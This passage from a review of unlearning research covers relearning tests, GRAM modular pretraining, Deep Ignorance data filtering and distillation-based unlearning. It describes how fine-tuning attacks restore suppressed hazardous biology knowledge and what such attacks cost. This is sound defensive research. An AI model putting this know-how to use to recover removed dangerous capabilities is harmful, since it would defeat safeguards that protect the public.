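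Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps (13 million tokens of biology), the weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 350 (92 million tokens). The filtered models had seen little biology, so they provide the comparison that was missing when VGG-19 and DistilBERT recovered after pruning. The SGTM model took about as long as they did, which suggests that it was mostly learning the subject afresh. However, when the team compared models with equal general ability, the SGTM model's loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same course, so some of the knowledge had probably survived in an easily recovered form.

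### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several topics at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive topic. A company could then leave the virology module on for a vetted virology laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

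In the main experiment on GRAM, a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code). Text on a topic always updated that topic's module and, half the time, also updated the shared parameters. Deleting a topic's module still left the model performing about as well on that topic as models that had never trained on it. Filtering the training data took five runs to produce the five combinations of topics tested, while GRAM took one.

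When every text was labelled, LoRA, which here means training a small add-on for each topic on top of a frozen, filtered model, did about as well as GRAM. When half the labels were missing, the models trained with filtering or LoRA performed as well on the removed topics as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. GRAM's figure is still high partly because training on general text gives a model much of what it needs to predict specialised text.

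As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed topic. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at it in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. The relearning test used 512 passages, about half a million tokens, a far weaker attack than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. Nobody yet knows whether training the model to follow instructions would blur the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. A question attached to the LessWrong announcement by Roland and colleagues is whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning and work out the missing knowledge for themselves.

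All these methods require the developer to name the topic and label at least some examples before training, so a behaviour discovered later has no module to delete. Shilov and colleagues mention a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training, but it has to extract that knowledge from wherever the network already stores it.

### Keeping the text out of pretraining

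The most direct way to avoid copies is never to train on the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the data filtering.

The filter has two stages. The first is a word search for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, where a smaller model judges whether the document as a whole belongs to the subject. Because the word search clears more than 90% of documents, the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the "strong filter" model, the second stage was skipped and every document with at least two of the terms was removed, about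 8% of the main training data.

Such a filter discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flags are relevant. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the question set that Farrell and colleagues used with SAE features. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after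 training that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text.

The order reversed when the team trained the models further on text about the unwanted subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that filtering had kept out.

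O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 training steps as many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with the abstract. The ability to use information in the prompt could be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could supply sensitive documents only to users it trusts.

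The results for knowledge may also not hold for general tendencies. Other groups have filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, without precise knowledge. If so, filtering would not have stopped GPT-2 from producing toxic text.

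Gathering a behaviour into one module might suit tendencies better. In a simulation, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed each behaviour to its own module. Only some attempts had labels, and the agent could tell which ones did. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid nearby unwanted squares when labels were present and to seek them when labels were absent. Using only the module for the wanted square worked better than ordinary training or filtering, even when the labels covered 1% of squares. But the task took place on a five-by-five grid, which is very different from producing abusive language.

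Filtering pretraining data does not require knowing where a network stores anything, but the filter has to exist before pretraining starts. A developer who discovers an unwanted ability afterwards would have to repeat the whole pretraining to use one.

### Training a student on the unlearned model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first use unlearning to suppress an ability in the teacher, then distil the teacher into a student. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs without receiving the weights in which the ability may still be hidden.

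Suppose an old copy of a fact adds 3 to the score of an answer, and unlearning has trained other neurons to subtract 3. The unlearned network, which serves as the teacher, shows no preference for the answer in its outputs. If further training weakens the opposing neurons by half, a preference of 1.5 returns. A student that starts from random weights only has to match the teacher's net effect of zero, which it can do without building either the copy or the opposing neurons. If it builds neither, further training can't bring back the preference by weakening opposing neurons.

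Lee and colleagues tested the premise of this argument by training two students to match an ideal teacher, a 100-million-parameter model trained on English but never on Korean. One student started as a model trained on both languages, and the other started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. But when the team then trained the models on Korean, the first student relearned it much faster than the second, which took about as long as the teacher. Models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in what they still contain.

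No ideal teacher exists, so the team made approximate ones with three unlearning methods. In every case the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on the teacher. In an arithmetic task meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, a teacher made with RMU still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the wanted ones. Its student resisted relearning less than the other students did. We would also expect a student to inherit information from a teacher that consistently ranks the right answer last, which is close to what gradient difference did in some layers when models unlearned facts about celebrities.

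Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation. Each weight becomes

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the weight after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how much of the original to discard. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.218. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers 95% of its performance on the material to be kept. Unlike selective pruning, this damages the whole network, so nobody has to judge which neurons carry the unwanted ability.

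The team compared robustness with the computing power used, scoring robustness from 0 (the model relearns as easily as after unlearning alone) to 1 (it resists relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data). For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the number of training steps, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only at about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, the method matched filtered retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These percentages appear to exclude the original model's training, which a developer who discovers a problem late has already completed.

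The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They used the method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Resistance to relearning improved in every test, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the distillation too early, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. More computing power might improve the results, but nobody has shown this at the scale of current commercial models.

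A developer can use distillation on a behaviour discovered after training, because distillation needs no labels or special modules in the original training run. It does require examples that bring out the behaviour, so that unlearning can first suppress it in the teacher. If the teacher still shows the behaviour on the text used for distillation, the student will learn it too.
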